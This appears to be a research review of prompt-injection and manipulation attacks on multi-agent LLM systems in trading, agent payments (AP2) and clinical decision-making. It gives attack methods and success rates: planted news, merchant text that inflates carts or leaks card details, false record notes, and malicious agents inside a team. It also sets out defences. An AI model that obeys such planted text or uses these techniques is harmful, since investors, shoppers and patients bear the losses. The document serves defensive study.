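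Even when an attack caused a trade, the price could move in the account's favour. Na and colleagues measured the financial effect of attacks by changing one day's decision, leaving the others alone and comparing the final value of the account. On average, an attempt on the risk manager cost the account $43 and an attempt on the researcher cost it $60, although attempts on the researcher succeeded only half as often. Fabricated news gained the account $4 per attempt. Reversing the trader's objective gained $40 on average because of a few very profitable days, but the median successful attack of this kind lost $85.

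A sustained attack did more damage. Without an attack, the voting system earned 12.3 percentage points more than an investor who bought and held the same assets. When a tenth of each day's news was false and meant to encourage buying, this advantage fell to 0.3 points. The central design's advantage fell less, from 5.4 points to 1.4.

These are estimates of relative harm, since the simulation ignored trading costs and the difference between the expected and actual price of each trade. They also measure only the victim's loss. An attacker who has already bought the shares profits if the agents' orders raise the price, but a single $100,000 account is too small to raise Apple's. The attacker would need many accounts that react to the same story, or a share that few people trade.

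### How planted posts change beliefs

An agent can become much more pessimistic and still hold its position, so its final decision may not show how far false information has spread. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured the change in agents' forecasts instead. The system it tested had three analysts, covering social media, news and company accounts, and a coordinator that combined their reports. Separate components then checked the risk and placed the order.

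The attacker planted strongly negative posts about Apple. When these made up 15% of the posts that the social media analyst read, its forecast score fell by 0.78 on average, compared with a run without the attack. At 75%, it fell by 1.41. The coordinator's score fell by 0.41 and 0.59, roughly half as much, probably because the other two analysts had sources that had not been tampered with. But when the planted posts were positive or negative at random, the coordinator's forecast moved further than the social media analyst's at every level tested.

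Sua and colleagues repeated the negative attack with other arrangements. The table shows the change in the final forecast and in the month's return.

| Arrangement | Forecast, 15% planted | Forecast, 75% planted | Return, 15% planted | Return, 75% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | −1.15 | −1.39 | −5.2 points | −5.4 points |
| One coordinator | −0.41 | −0.59 | −0.6 | −4.4 |
| Two coordinators that exchange views | −0.28 | −0.48 | −0.3 | −1.4 |
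| One coordinator for each side of the argument | −0.40 | −0.59 | −0.5 | −1.3 |
| Three coordinators with overlapping evidence | −0.31 | −0.40 | +0.1 | −0.8 |

The single agent again did worst. When one coordinator made the case for buying and another made the case for selling, the final forecast was almost as distorted as with one ordinary coordinator, but the loss at 75% was less than a third as large. A team that monitors only its agents' forecasts could therefore misjudge the financial damage, as could a team that counts changed decisions.

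The results cover only Apple's shares in November 2021 and come from GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. The researchers obtained a similar ranking with Qwen2.5-7B, which is also small. Both models were released well after 2021, so their training data may have included how Apple's shares moved that month.

In an experiment by Na and colleagues, false news intended to prompt buying succeeded on 54.5% of the available days for Microsoft and on 4.9% for Tesla. This suggests that including more companies could change the estimates substantially, whereas Sua and colleagues argue that more companies and months would mainly make them more precise. Sua and colleagues acknowledge that market conditions could matter too, because negative posts may agree with the facts when prices are falling.

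The percentages also refer to the posts that the analyst read. An attacker might have to publish far more for planted posts to make up 15% of those, depending on how the system selects posts. The experiment shows the effect of planted posts that reach the analyst, but not how hard it is to get them there.

### Controls missing from published designs

Wang and Saxena examined 15 published designs for trading agents. No paper described a way to halt trading without waiting for a language model, and none required the system both to record where a story came from and to confirm it with a second source. TradingAgents took more than four minutes to reach a decision even in its fastest configuration, so a risk-manager agent that takes part in its debate could easily respond too late.

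They also inspected the code of the seven designs that had released it. None had a limit on losses or holdings that was enforced outside the model. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk agent and an automatic loss limit, but the released code contains neither. ContestTrade runs code written by the model directly on the operator's machine, so instructions planted in a headline could cause harmful code to run there, as well as a bad trade.

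These are research prototypes, and none of the releases includes code for sending orders to a broker. An investment firm may have added the missing controls to its own system. Someone who connects a prototype to a brokerage account without those controls would be relying on the model alone.

### Whether many agents could move a market

Different firms' agents may make the same mistake because they use similar models or read the same news. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, estimated how much of this risk would remain in a large group. They separated each trade into a part that moves the price towards its true value and a remainder. If the remainder has variance σ² and the average correlation between agents is ρ, the variance of the average remainder of N agents is:

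(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as more agents join, but the second does not. Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and found a variance of 0.021 for one model, which averaging more models could not reduce below 0.010. More capable models also tended to be more alike, although the 21 pairs compared came from the same seven models and so were not independent.

Similar behaviour among agents is useful when the information they share is correct. In a simulated market for one asset, Ross and colleagues replaced traders who bought and sold at random with language-model agents, and the price followed the asset's true value more closely. They then showed every agent eight comments in each round, all claiming that the displayed estimate of fair value was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were language-model agents, the average pricing error rose to between five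 and seven times its baseline. With these comments, 42% of the orders from Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved the price in the right direction, compared with 100% when the comments were harmless.

This was a severe test because the comments all told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, and each simulated market contained copies of a single model. A person who believed the comments would have sold too. The danger comes from many traders believing the same source at once, and a widely used model could increase their number.

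Wang and Saxena tested a single false headline instead. They first gave three models an account holding 300 shares in a company, along with an unsourced report that the US securities regulator was investigating the company. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold shares in every case, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 77% of cases. Nearly every sale covered the whole holding.

Some models recognised famous hoaxes, which made them look more resistant to planted information than they were. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of an attack on the White House. Gemini sold only 28% of the time when it read the original message, and many of its replies identified the event. When the researchers replaced Barack Obama's name with "the President", it sold 96% of the time. Luna usually held and asked for confirmation when it read the altered message, so at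 least one model showed some caution that did not depend on the name.

The researchers then placed copies of these agents in a simulated market. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, at a different moment from the others, based on the choices the researchers had measured. Other traders bought whenever the price fell below the asset's true value of $100. The researchers defined a flash crash as a price fall of at least 5% within the hour. The false headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% with 200 and 100% with 300.

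The 200 agents held only 60,000 shares between them. The same market could absorb a sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes with a fall of 2.6%. The agents caused a larger fall because each sold all its shares in one order, and all the orders arrived within four minutes.

Small changes to these conditions made a large difference near the threshold. When each agent split its sale into four orders, 200 agents no longer caused a crash, though 400 always did. When the agents' decision times ranged from one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in 13% of runs and 600 in 97%. Crashing a larger market also took more agents. A market five times as deep crashed in every run with 1,500 agents.

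### Which controls stopped the simulated crashes

Falling prices could set off selling even without a false headline. DeepSeek agents tended to sell after a sharp fall if they were already losing money, so their sales could trigger more sales. The table shows the average deepest price fall with 400 DeepSeek agents after the false headline, after a sale of 120,000 shares, and after a larger sale that imitated the American flash crash of 2010.

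| Control | False headline | Large sale | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Agents need a second source for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Fixed limits on holdings and losses | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic freeze after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Requiring a second source stopped agents from acting on the headline, but not from selling in response to prices. The check would also fail if the second outlet had copied the first. When half of the 400 agents lacked the check, the headline caused a crash in 88% of runs.

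The automatic freeze worked in all three cases. Ordinary software blocked an agent's new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without using the model. However, it sometimes stopped trading when nothing was wrong. In an hour without a shock, it was triggered 0.6 times on average for the DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times for the Gemini agents.

The fixed limits stopped an account from trading once it had lost 3%. A more familiar rule, which automatically sells the holding at that point, made the shocks much worse. Under that rule, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each group of forced sales pushed other accounts over their limits.

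An exchange's safeguards may not respond to this pattern. American exchanges pause trading in a large company's shares when the price stays at the edge of a permitted band, which moves with the average price over the previous five minutes. In 300 runs with the false headline, trading never paused, because the average fell along with the price.

Wang and Saxena's agents were much simpler than the pipelines that Na and colleagues attacked. Each decision came from one model that could not look up the story. Wang and Saxena also tried a prompt in which analysts summarised the situation and a risk manager urged caution. The models still sold in most cases, but no separate agent could object. The market also had only one asset, whose true value never changed. The thresholds are therefore weak evidence of how many real accounts it would take to crash a particular share.

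### What has happened in real markets

False news has moved share prices. A fake press release in 2000 cut the market value of the electronics company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes, and the false Associated Press message cut the value of American shares by $136 billion in minutes, according to Wang and Saxena. The 2010 crash showed that automated selling can make a fall worse. These events involved people and older trading software, so they support parts of the mechanism but do not show that language-model agents would behave the same way.

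Central bankers think the risk could grow. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June 2026 that agents could amplify volatility if they responded similarly to the same triggers. She also said that investors were still using AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*. The Bank was working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to study whether agents encourage herding.

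In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, also warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The committee's assessment that month considered agents at different institutions reacting to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

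The Bank's July report warned that "correlated momentum-driven positions" could worsen a fall in share prices. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) shows that this warning, which is easy to confuse with the others, concerned investors' bets on AI companies.

There seems to be no public evidence that language-model agents have caused a market-wide fall. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes crashes and simultaneous sales by such agents as plausible, and treats simulations mainly as a way to generate hypotheses. That seems the right way to use the results from Ross and colleagues and from Wang and Saxena. These simulations identify conditions that regulators could look for, such as many accounts selling their entire holdings in response to one source.

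The American broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents by September 2026. The 1,500 agents in the deeper simulated market would equal about 1% of that total. The total does not show how many of those accounts trade the same share, use the same model or act within the same few minutes. A regulator could find out by requiring brokers to label orders from agents and record the model and news sources used for each order.

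## Payment instructions and bank operations

When an agent buys something for a customer, the shop and the card issuer need evidence that the customer approved the purchase. Until now they could usually rely on the customer pressing a button on a website. When an agent places the order, a false message can change who is paid, how much, what the customer gets, or what the customer appears to have agreed to. Banks face a related problem in their own operations, where one agent may open an account because another has reported that the applicant is genuine.

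### From a request to a settled payment

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as an open way to record what a customer has authorised an agent to buy. It works alongside A2A and MCP. Version 0.2 followed in April 2026, and AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* still described that version in late August.

AP2 divides a purchase among five roles. The shopping agent chooses the goods and fills a cart, and the merchant sells them. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment, and the merchant's payment processor collects the money. The trusted surface is a screen that shows the purchase to the customer and obtains their consent, and it must not use a language model.

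Suppose a customer asks for one camera costing no more than $50 and stays to approve the purchase.

| Step | What a false message could change | Check under AP2 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads listings and fills a cart | Goods, amount and choice of merchant | None yet |
| The merchant signs the checkout, a record of the goods and price | Goods or amount, if the merchant is dishonest | Nobody can alter the checkout unnoticed after this |
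| The agent asks the credential provider for payment options | Whose card the agent sees | None in the signed record |
| The trusted surface shows the purchase, and the customer approves it | Consent, if the customer misunderstands the terms | The customer's signature |
| The credential provider issues a payment token | Payee or amount | The signature on the payment authorisation |
| The merchant starts the payment | Goods | The approved checkout matches the one it signed |
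| The processor collects the money and issues a receipt | Payee or amount | The token belongs to this checkout |

The customer's approval produces two signed authorisations, which AP2 calls mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers the payee, amount and card, and goes to the credential provider and the processor. Both contain the same hash, a short code computed from the signed checkout:

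code in Checkout Mandate = code in Payment Mandate = hash(signed checkout)

Changing even one character of the checkout would produce a different code. A thief who steals the Payment Mandate for a $50 camera therefore cannot use it to pay for a $500 phone.

The customer can also leave before the agent has found anything, after signing open mandates. These specify the agent's public key and set limits such as the acceptable items, the allowed payees and the highest amount. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs closed mandates for that purchase with its own private key. The merchant and the credential provider use ordinary software to check the closed mandates against the customer's limits. A merchant that has doubts can send the purchase back to the customer for approval.

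In version 0.2 of the specification, the amount limit is meant to be a whole number of cents, but one example in the documentation writes it as 100.50. If one company's program wrote the limit in cents and another's read it in dollars, the limit would be a hundred times too high. The specification also doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, so a company with several buying agents has to write its own rules for which agents may use a mandate.

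### How a $50 request becomes an $80 purchase

AP2's designers assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so they rely on limits to contain the damage. The limits help only if they match what the customer wanted. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same camera request to show how the limits can stop matching. In this example, the customer plans to leave, and the shopping agent consists of several smaller agents. One of them, the consent agent, compares the proposed limits with the request and should warn if the amount is too high or a restriction is missing.

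1. An update to the consent agent's prompt weakens this rule. The agent may now accept a difference if the surrounding information seems to justify it.
2. A dishonest merchant states in its catalogue that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and that checkout will determine the payee.
3. The merchant's quotation tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and names no payee. The shopping agent copies the range into the open Payment Mandate and leaves out any restriction on payees.
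4. The consent agent accepts the merchant's explanation and raises no warning.
5. The trusted surface describes a camera expected to cost $50, with an $80 ceiling and no fixed payee as room for adjustment at checkout. The customer approves.
6. The merchant issues a checkout for the same camera at $80, and the shopping agent signs it.

Every signature is valid and the price is within the signed limit. The error occurred when the merchant's claim about the price became part of the customer's authorisation.

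Aviv and colleagues propose that the trusted surface display the exact maximum, point out any missing payee restriction, and refuse to sign a limit above the customer's own. That refusal would have stopped this purchase even if the customer had ignored the screen. It requires the software to keep the original $50 figure where the agents cannot change it.

Another of their demonstrations depends on tools that several companies share. A merchant registers a quotation tool under a name close to that of the genuine one, and some of the shopping agent's requests go to the wrong tool. The false tool returns correct prices, so nothing looks wrong, but it also receives the transaction's identifier. The merchant then uses the identifier to call functions reserved for the credential provider, which accepts the call because it arrives through a legitimate connection.

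The researchers ran these demonstrations on a testbed they built, because they found no complete public deployment of AP2. The demonstrations show that the attacks are feasible, but not how often a real system would have all the necessary weaknesses.

The researchers catalogued 48 threats and rated eight as high-risk. Their score averages a conventional severity rating with a measure of how much the threat depends on agent behaviour, then reduces the result by 3% because the attacks are demonstrations. This method ranks conventional attacks lower. Replaying a mandate has a conventional severity of 8.9 out of 10 but scores only 6.3 with a single agent and 6.7 with several, just below the high-risk threshold of 7. A bank should therefore not treat the eight as a complete list of what to fix first.

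### How often attacks on AP2 agents succeed

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) reported an early test of version 0.1. They asked an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash for outdoor basketball shoes, with ten trials per condition. The agent ranked a product first every time the merchant's description contained a hidden instruction, and never without the instruction. When a malicious user tried to obtain other customers' data, the agent disclosed some in two of ten trials.

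*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) reports a larger test on the unmodified sample code for version 0.2. In this test, the customer was honest, and the attack came from text that a merchant controlled.

| Merchant's text | Result the attacker wants | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to look up another customer's payment methods | A description of that customer's card reaches the agent | 90% of 50 |
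| An instruction to change the cart | The cart contains a wrong item, price or payee | 56% of 50 |
| A claim that the cheaper product is discontinued and a dearer one replaces it | The agent recommends the dearer product | 73.3% of 90 |

The first two rows come from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the sample code's default model, and the third from its successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The lookup attack exposed a label such as "Mastercard ending in 4242", which is less damaging than a full card number. The researchers improved the attackers' wording over three rounds, and in the first, the lookup attack succeeded 32% of the time and the cart attack 14%. The higher rates therefore apply to an attacker who has practised, which is realistic when the sample code is public.

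The third attack is the hardest to stop because its text contains no instruction, only a statement about stock of the kind honest merchants make every day. It succeeded between 23.3% and 73.3% of the time on 17 Google models, and 41.1% of the time on GPT-5.5. It succeeded only 1.2% of the time on Claude Opus 5, which often avoided it by proposing to check the claim with the merchant or by suggesting a third product.

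How the text reached the assistant also mattered. Google's consumer assistant rejected the strongest claim in all eight trials when Louck and colleagues pasted it into the chat, but recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials when it read the same sentence on a web page. It never recommended that product when the page omitted the claim. A company that tests its shopping agent only by typing attacks into the chat could easily miss this vulnerability.

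These rates cover wrong lookups, carts and recommendations, not completed payments. No real customers took part. Some customers would have noticed an unfamiliar item before approving it, but few would have recognised a false claim about discontinued stock.

The sample agent for customers who stay to approve the purchase sets no limits in its mandates, while the sample agent for absent customers sets an allowed payee and a maximum amount. Louck and colleagues applied those two limits to manipulated purchases from 27 models. The payee list rejected all 634 redirected payments, and a maximum equal to the requested price rejected all 534 inflated ones. All 597 purchases with an unrequested extra item passed because the total had not changed. AP2 also lets the customer list acceptable items, which should catch an extra item, but the researchers did not test this.

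The researchers propose three further controls. The credential provider would identify the customer from their login, so the agent could not name another account. Ordinary software would compare the cart with a saved copy of the listing that the agent displayed. If the customer had set no budget, the software would also ask them before buying anything more expensive than the cheapest suitable product.

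The first two controls blocked the lookup and cart attacks without rejecting any legitimate purchase in the tests. They stopped none of the 68 carts affected by false stock claims, because each contained a genuine product at its displayed price. The third control flagged all 68, but it also interrupted all 16 legitimate purchases of more expensive products where the customer had given no budget, and none of the eight where the customer had given one. Stating a budget therefore prevents many of these interruptions, although a merchant could still steer customers towards a worse product at the same price.

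### The card networks and disputed purchases

Mastercard and Google have developed a related standard called Verifiable Intent, which Google describes as a tamper-proof log of the agent actions that a user has authorised. According to Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for login standards, AP2 defines how customers give and delegate consent, and Verifiable Intent defines how to represent and check that consent as evidence.

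Google and Mastercard have contributed both of these to the FIDO Alliance, whose payments working group has chairs from Mastercard and Visa. The card networks are therefore helping to shape a common standard, but their participation does not show that many customers already pay this way.

Louck and colleagues point out that Verifiable Intent helps with disputes after a purchase but cannot prevent a bad purchase. In the camera example, it might even favour the merchant, because an accurate log would show that the customer approved a ceiling of $80. To support a complaint, the customer would also need a record of the original $50 request and of the merchant's claim that persuaded the agents to raise it.

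The seller's identity can also be uncertain. In a marketplace, the mandate may name only the marketplace, even though a smaller merchant set the price and ships the goods. Aviv and colleagues warn that the signatures then identify the marketplace but not the merchant responsible for any problem.

AP2 does not decide who bears the loss. Its mandates and receipts are evidence used under the payment networks' own liability rules, and the specification leaves others to decide how to handle disputes and how long companies keep records.

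### A false "identity verified" message

The bank and figures in this example are invented. A criminal applies for an account in another person's name, using a forged passport and a doctored video. The bank's identity agent compares the two, finds that the faces match, and sends "identity verified" to the agent that opens accounts. That agent also writes the status to the customer record.

| Time | Message or record | What another agent does with it |
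|---|---|---|
| Monday, 10:00 | "Identity verified" | The account agent opens an account |
| Monday, 10:05 | Customer record with verified status | The credit agent retrieves the named person's credit history |
| Tuesday | "Good credit, low risk" | The lending agent pays a $5,000 loan into the account |
| Thursday | $8,000 arrives from victims of another fraud | The fraud agent lowers its risk score because the customer is verified |
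| Thursday, an hour later | "No fraud alert" | The payment agent sends all $13,000 abroad |

The credit history is genuine but belongs to the person whose name the criminal used, so it makes the application look stronger without confirming who applied. The fraud agent's assessment isn't independent either, because it relies on the same verified status. All three favourable findings in the file therefore depend on one comparison of two forged items.

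A false value, such as the salary on a doctored payslip, may work better for the criminal than a hidden command to an agent, as it did in the suppliers' documents that Watson and colleagues tested.

A more precise message would show the credit agent what remains uncertain, for example "Face matches passport; passport not checked with the issuer; applicant not contacted through known details". It should also include the application's identifier and the time of the check, so that nobody can reuse an old result for a different person. The bank can then decide which actions each result permits.

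Suppose the bank lets a new account send no more than $500 in total until a separate check confirms the customer's identity, for instance by contacting the named person through details that another bank already held. The $13,000 loss would then fall to at most $500, but honest new customers would have to wait longer for full use of their accounts.

If a payment agent treats the absence of a fraud alert as approval, an attacker can get a fraudulent payment released by suppressing the alert. A forged alert may also lead the bank to freeze an innocent customer's wages. The payment agent should therefore wait for explicit clearance from the fraud check before releasing a large transfer, and an unconfirmed alert should perhaps hold only the suspicious payment, not the whole account.

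Correcting the identity record after a fraud does not reverse the actions that other agents have already taken based on it. Staff would have to find the account, the loan and each transfer that depended on the verified status. By then the money may have passed through several other banks.

### Losses by agents that control wallets

Some agents can move cryptocurrency without a bank or card issuer, and the transfers are usually irreversible. Na and colleagues note that deployed agents have lost six-figure sums, in some cases because an agent took a harmful action that no control prevented, and in others because an attacker's input led an agent to send the attacker money.

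Two cases are often used to illustrate this risk. Entry 1003 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, records the loss of 55.5 ether in March 2025, and a 2026 case involved about $442,000. We can't tell from the amounts alone whether an attacker was responsible or whether another agent passed on the request. Na and colleagues do not attribute the losses they mention to messages between agents, so such cases are better evidence about the risks of giving an agent control of money than about the security of its communication.

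Checking the source of a request can stop an attacker's message but will not catch an agent's own arithmetic mistake. Wallet software that limits the size of each transfer and the daily total would reduce losses from both, provided the agent cannot change the limits.

### Responsibility, records and outside providers

Existing rules for financial firms cover much of this technology, even where they do not mention agents. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, a financial firm remains fully responsible for its obligations when it buys technology services from an outside provider. Firms must keep a register of those contracts and report major technology incidents to their supervisor. A bank that uses a vendor's identity agent therefore cannot shift responsibility for the false account in the example above to the vendor.

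DORA's duties are general, so the bank still has to decide what its agents should record. For an account opening, useful records would include the documents the identity agent read, the checks it performed, the exact message it sent, and every later decision that used the result. The bank's contract with the vendor should give it access to the vendor's part of that record. Neither A2A nor AP2 will provide the full record by default, because A2A hides an agent's internal work from its clients and AP2 sets no retention period.

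Many banks may lack even basic controls over AI. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by the compliance company Wolters Kluwer, which found that 72% of American banks had no way to shut down an AI model quickly or no procedure for reporting its failures. The figure covers AI models in general and combines two gaps, so it does not show how many banks could stop a payment agent.

In June 2026, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission 13 questions about similar and herd-like decisions by trading agents at registered brokerages. The questions placed no new duties on banks that use agents to check identities or release payments.

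## Patient records, clinical teams and insurance approval in healthcare

In the bank example, several agents relied on one customer record marked "verified". Agents can rely on a hospital patient's record in the same way, because the doctors, pharmacists, billing staff and insurers they assist all work from it. The record also contains a lot of free text, some copied from earlier notes or other organisations, which gives an attacker many places to plant a false statement.

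### Clinical discussion and insurance approval

In one workflow, several agents discuss a patient's case and recommend a diagnosis or treatment. The research system MedAgents recruits agents to act as specialists from the relevant fields. Each agent analyses the case, then the group votes on a combined report and revises it until they agree. Another system, MDAgents, first rates how complex the case is, then gives it to a single clinician agent, a team or several teams.

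The other workflow is prior authorization, the approval that American insurers often require a doctor to obtain before certain treatments. An agent at the clinic can gather the notes and test results that the insurer wants and send the request. An agent at the insurer can compare these records with the coverage rules and recommend approval, refusal or a request for more information. Practices average 40 of these authorization requests per physician each week, which take physicians and staff 13 hours, according to LA Times Studios' *Athelas Claims a First in Agentic Practice Management* (2026).

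The clinical discussion systems are research prototypes. Athni (2026) writes in *Emerging Risks of AI-to-AI Interactions in Health Care* that most systems that take over clinical responsibility from people are still being developed or piloted. Hospitals are increasingly using systems with less independence for preliminary triage, scheduling and coordinating operating rooms.

AI agents are already used in insurance work, although most of the evidence comes from vendors. SuperDial says its agents have completed more than 10 million calls to insurers, and that automated systems now answer some of those calls (company press release in Business News This Week, *SuperDial has made ten million calls between providers and payers*). Cohere Health says its software reaches 25 million people in 17 health plans and that humans keep control of critical decisions (LA Times Studios, *How Clinical Intelligence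 Eliminates Health Plan Friction*, 2026). Highmark's Apex checks charts against clinical criteria, and a human auditor makes the final decision.

Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, is running a pilot called WISeR in six states. In Washington, one contractor approved 47% of the requests it had decided by 30 March, according to an advocacy group's report described in Healthcare Uncovered's *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI*. The figure does not show how many of the refusals were wrong, or whether software caused them. The same report cites patent filings by UnitedHealth subsidiaries for software that could write requests, assess them, appeal against refusals and review the appeals. The group acknowledges that a patent does not show that a company has deployed the technology.

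### A planted note that every agent reads

A newborn whose mother has HIV may need zidovudine, a drug that helps prevent infection. In an example from *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026), MDAgents correctly recommended the drug. After the researchers added a note to the record claiming that expert consensus favoured reassurance, it recommended reassurance and follow-up instead.

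They repeated this kind of attack on 591 questions from MedQA, a collection based on the American medical licensing exam. For each question they chose a wrong answer at random and added a passage supporting it to the end of the record. Two of the eight types of passage they tried were commands, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions. The other six used persuasion, such as an invented study or a fake alert from the hospital's software. The attacker could not see the agents' messages or change anything except the added passage.

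The table shows how often the system switched to the attacker's answer, as a percentage of the questions it had answered correctly without the passage. The last two columns show the averages for each type.

| System | All eight passages | Two commands | Six persuasive passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, Qwen3.8-27B | 28.7 | 42 | 24 |
| MDAgents, Qwen3.8-27B | 26.8 | 32 | 25 |
| MedAgents, Qwen3.8-27B | 21.7 | 33 | 18 |
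| Single model, Llama 3.3 70B | 52.2 | 99 | 37 |
| MDAgents, Llama 3.3 70B | 60.9 | 98 | 48 |

With Qwen, MDAgents did slightly better than the single model, but only on passages that contained commands. It was no better at resisting persuasion, and with Llama it was clearly worse. MedAgents did better than the single Qwen model on both kinds of passage, but still gave the attacker's answer in about one case in five. MDAgents gives some cases to one agent, so its results don't reflect only the effect of discussion.

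Sakib and colleagues attribute the weak protection to every agent reading the same planted passage. In the teams that MDAgents assembled with Llama, most agents agreed on a wrong answer in about one in five records without an attack. The planted passage raised this to almost two thirds, and the wrong answer was then nearly always the attacker's. In the trading experiments by Na and colleagues, teams resisted planted news better than a single agent did, but the attacker usually corrupted only one analyst's source.

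Using a model trained further on medical data did not stop the attacks from working either. On 100 questions with MedGemma-27B, they succeeded 53.7% of the time against MDAgents and 44.9% against MedAgents.

Another benchmark required the system to write a recommendation instead of choosing from a list. The attacker placed an unsafe recommendation in one of the documents the system consulted. When MDAgents ran on Qwen, a separate model classified 26.5% of its answers as harmful, compared with 28.9% for the single model.

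### Checking judgments against findings

Most defences against prompt injection look for commands, so they tend to miss a note that reads like ordinary clinical writing. Even with whichever of seven existing defences worked best, the expert-consensus note succeeded against MDAgents in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama.

But when Sakib and colleagues asked a model that had followed a planted passage to compare it with the patient's findings, the model rejected the passage as unsupported 84% to 89% of the time. The researchers based their defence on this result.

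1. A small model labels each sentence in the record as a finding or a judgment. Findings include symptoms, examination results and test results. Judgments include diagnoses, recommendations and instructions.
2. A larger model checks whether any of the judgments supports the system's decision or rules out an alternative. If none does, the decision stands.
3. Otherwise, the larger model compares each judgment with the findings alone, using its own medical knowledge. It does not see the system's decision.
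4. Software removes the judgments that fail, and the agents decide again.

The newborn's record also contained a genuine judgment that a detectable amount of virus put the baby at high risk. That judgment passed because the findings supported it. The expert-consensus note failed, and MDAgents again recommended zidovudine.

When the researchers left out the separation in the first step, the checking model saw the planted note among its evidence, and the note succeeded in 33% to 40% of cases instead of 10%.

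With all four steps, the average attack success rate on MedQA fell to between 3.7% and 7.4%, depending on the system. Accuracy without an attack changed by less than one percentage point, and the checks cost about $2 per 1,000 records. The defence was less effective on written recommendations, where 14.1% of MDAgents' answers with Qwen were still harmful.

The defence also removes some good advice. Adding a true note to each MedQA record raised MDAgents' accuracy with Qwen from 89% to 98%, but the defence reduced it to 93%. On the hardest set of questions, a true note raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, and the defence cut it to 52%. The checking model keeps a note only if it can confirm the claim, so it is most likely to discard a specialist's opinion when that opinion depends on knowledge the model lacks. A hospital could exempt notes whose author it has confirmed, but an intruder with a specialist's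 login would then escape the check.

### What would defeat the defence

A persistent attacker can still succeed fairly often. Sakib and colleagues let an attacking model see the system's answer and rewrite its passage up to five times. The attack succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases with the defence and 54% to 84% without it. Someone who plants text in a referral letter may never see the system's answer, but a user or a dishonest employee might.

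A false finding would be a more basic problem. Suppose the attacker changes the mother's test result from detectable virus to undetectable. The first model would correctly label the result as a finding, and the next would use it as evidence. The defence might then remove the genuine warning that the baby is at high risk. Sakib and colleagues exclude false findings from the defence's scope and say that hospitals have to check findings at their source, in this case the laboratory's system.

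In tests, an attack that presented a recommendation as a finding succeeded in only 3% of cases against the protected MDAgents. This is little evidence that the protection would stop a false laboratory value, which does not need to be disguised as a finding.

The records in these experiments were also short exam questions and benchmark texts. A real patient's findings are spread across many notes and may contradict one another, which could make both the labelling and the comparison harder. The researchers did not study how an attacker would get the passage into a record.

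### Attackers inside the discussion

If the attacker controls an agent instead of the patient's record, the other agents still have accurate information. Whether they use it depends partly on how the system treats agreement among agents.

Bashir, Han and Shamszaman (2025), in *Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus*, gave an AI doctor four assistants that all recommended the same wrong treatment. For chronic high blood pressure, for example, the assistants claimed that safety concerns ruled out lisinopril, a standard drug, and recommended hydroxyzine, an antihistamine. In the main test, on 50 questions with Llama 3.3 70B, the doctor gave a harmful answer 98% of the time, whether it was told to respect the majority or to reason independently. When fixed rules made it accept any recommendation from more than three assistants, the rate was 100%. A verifier that compared each prescription with the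 correct treatment reduced the rate to zero.

These figures call for considerable caution. The 100% result follows directly from the fixed rules. The researchers also counted any departure from the reference answer, even a different dose, as harmful, and did not report how often the doctor made such errors without an attack. In a smaller trial with only two assistants, the independent doctor failed while the majority-following doctor did not, which suggests that some of the independent doctor's failures were ordinary dosing errors. The verifier used the same reference answers as the scoring. Its perfect result shows that a check works when it already has the right answer, but a hospital's guidelines will not provide a clear answer in every case.

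*MedSentry* (Chen, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) tested teams of five agents based on GPT-4o, with one malicious agent in each team. The malicious agent invented citations, fabricated evidence and claimed that other professionals agreed. The teams responded to 5,000 harmful medical requests, and another model scored their answers against the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

The malicious agent reduced the safety score by 8.7% to 9.6% when all the agents wrote to a shared pool, but by only 2.6% to 2.7% in a decentralised team. More discussion could help the attacker. In teams with a central leader, the score for the opening part of the answer fell by 6.0% after one round and by 17.2% after three. Adding honest agents reduced the damage, especially in the shared pool, where the loss fell from about 13% with three agents to under 9% with six.

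An ethics score is a poor indicator of how many patients would receive the wrong treatment, so these drops in the score cannot be compared with the success rates in the newborn experiment. Researchers would have to test a dishonest agent and a planted note on the same patients, with the same measure, to find out whether the agent is less dangerous.

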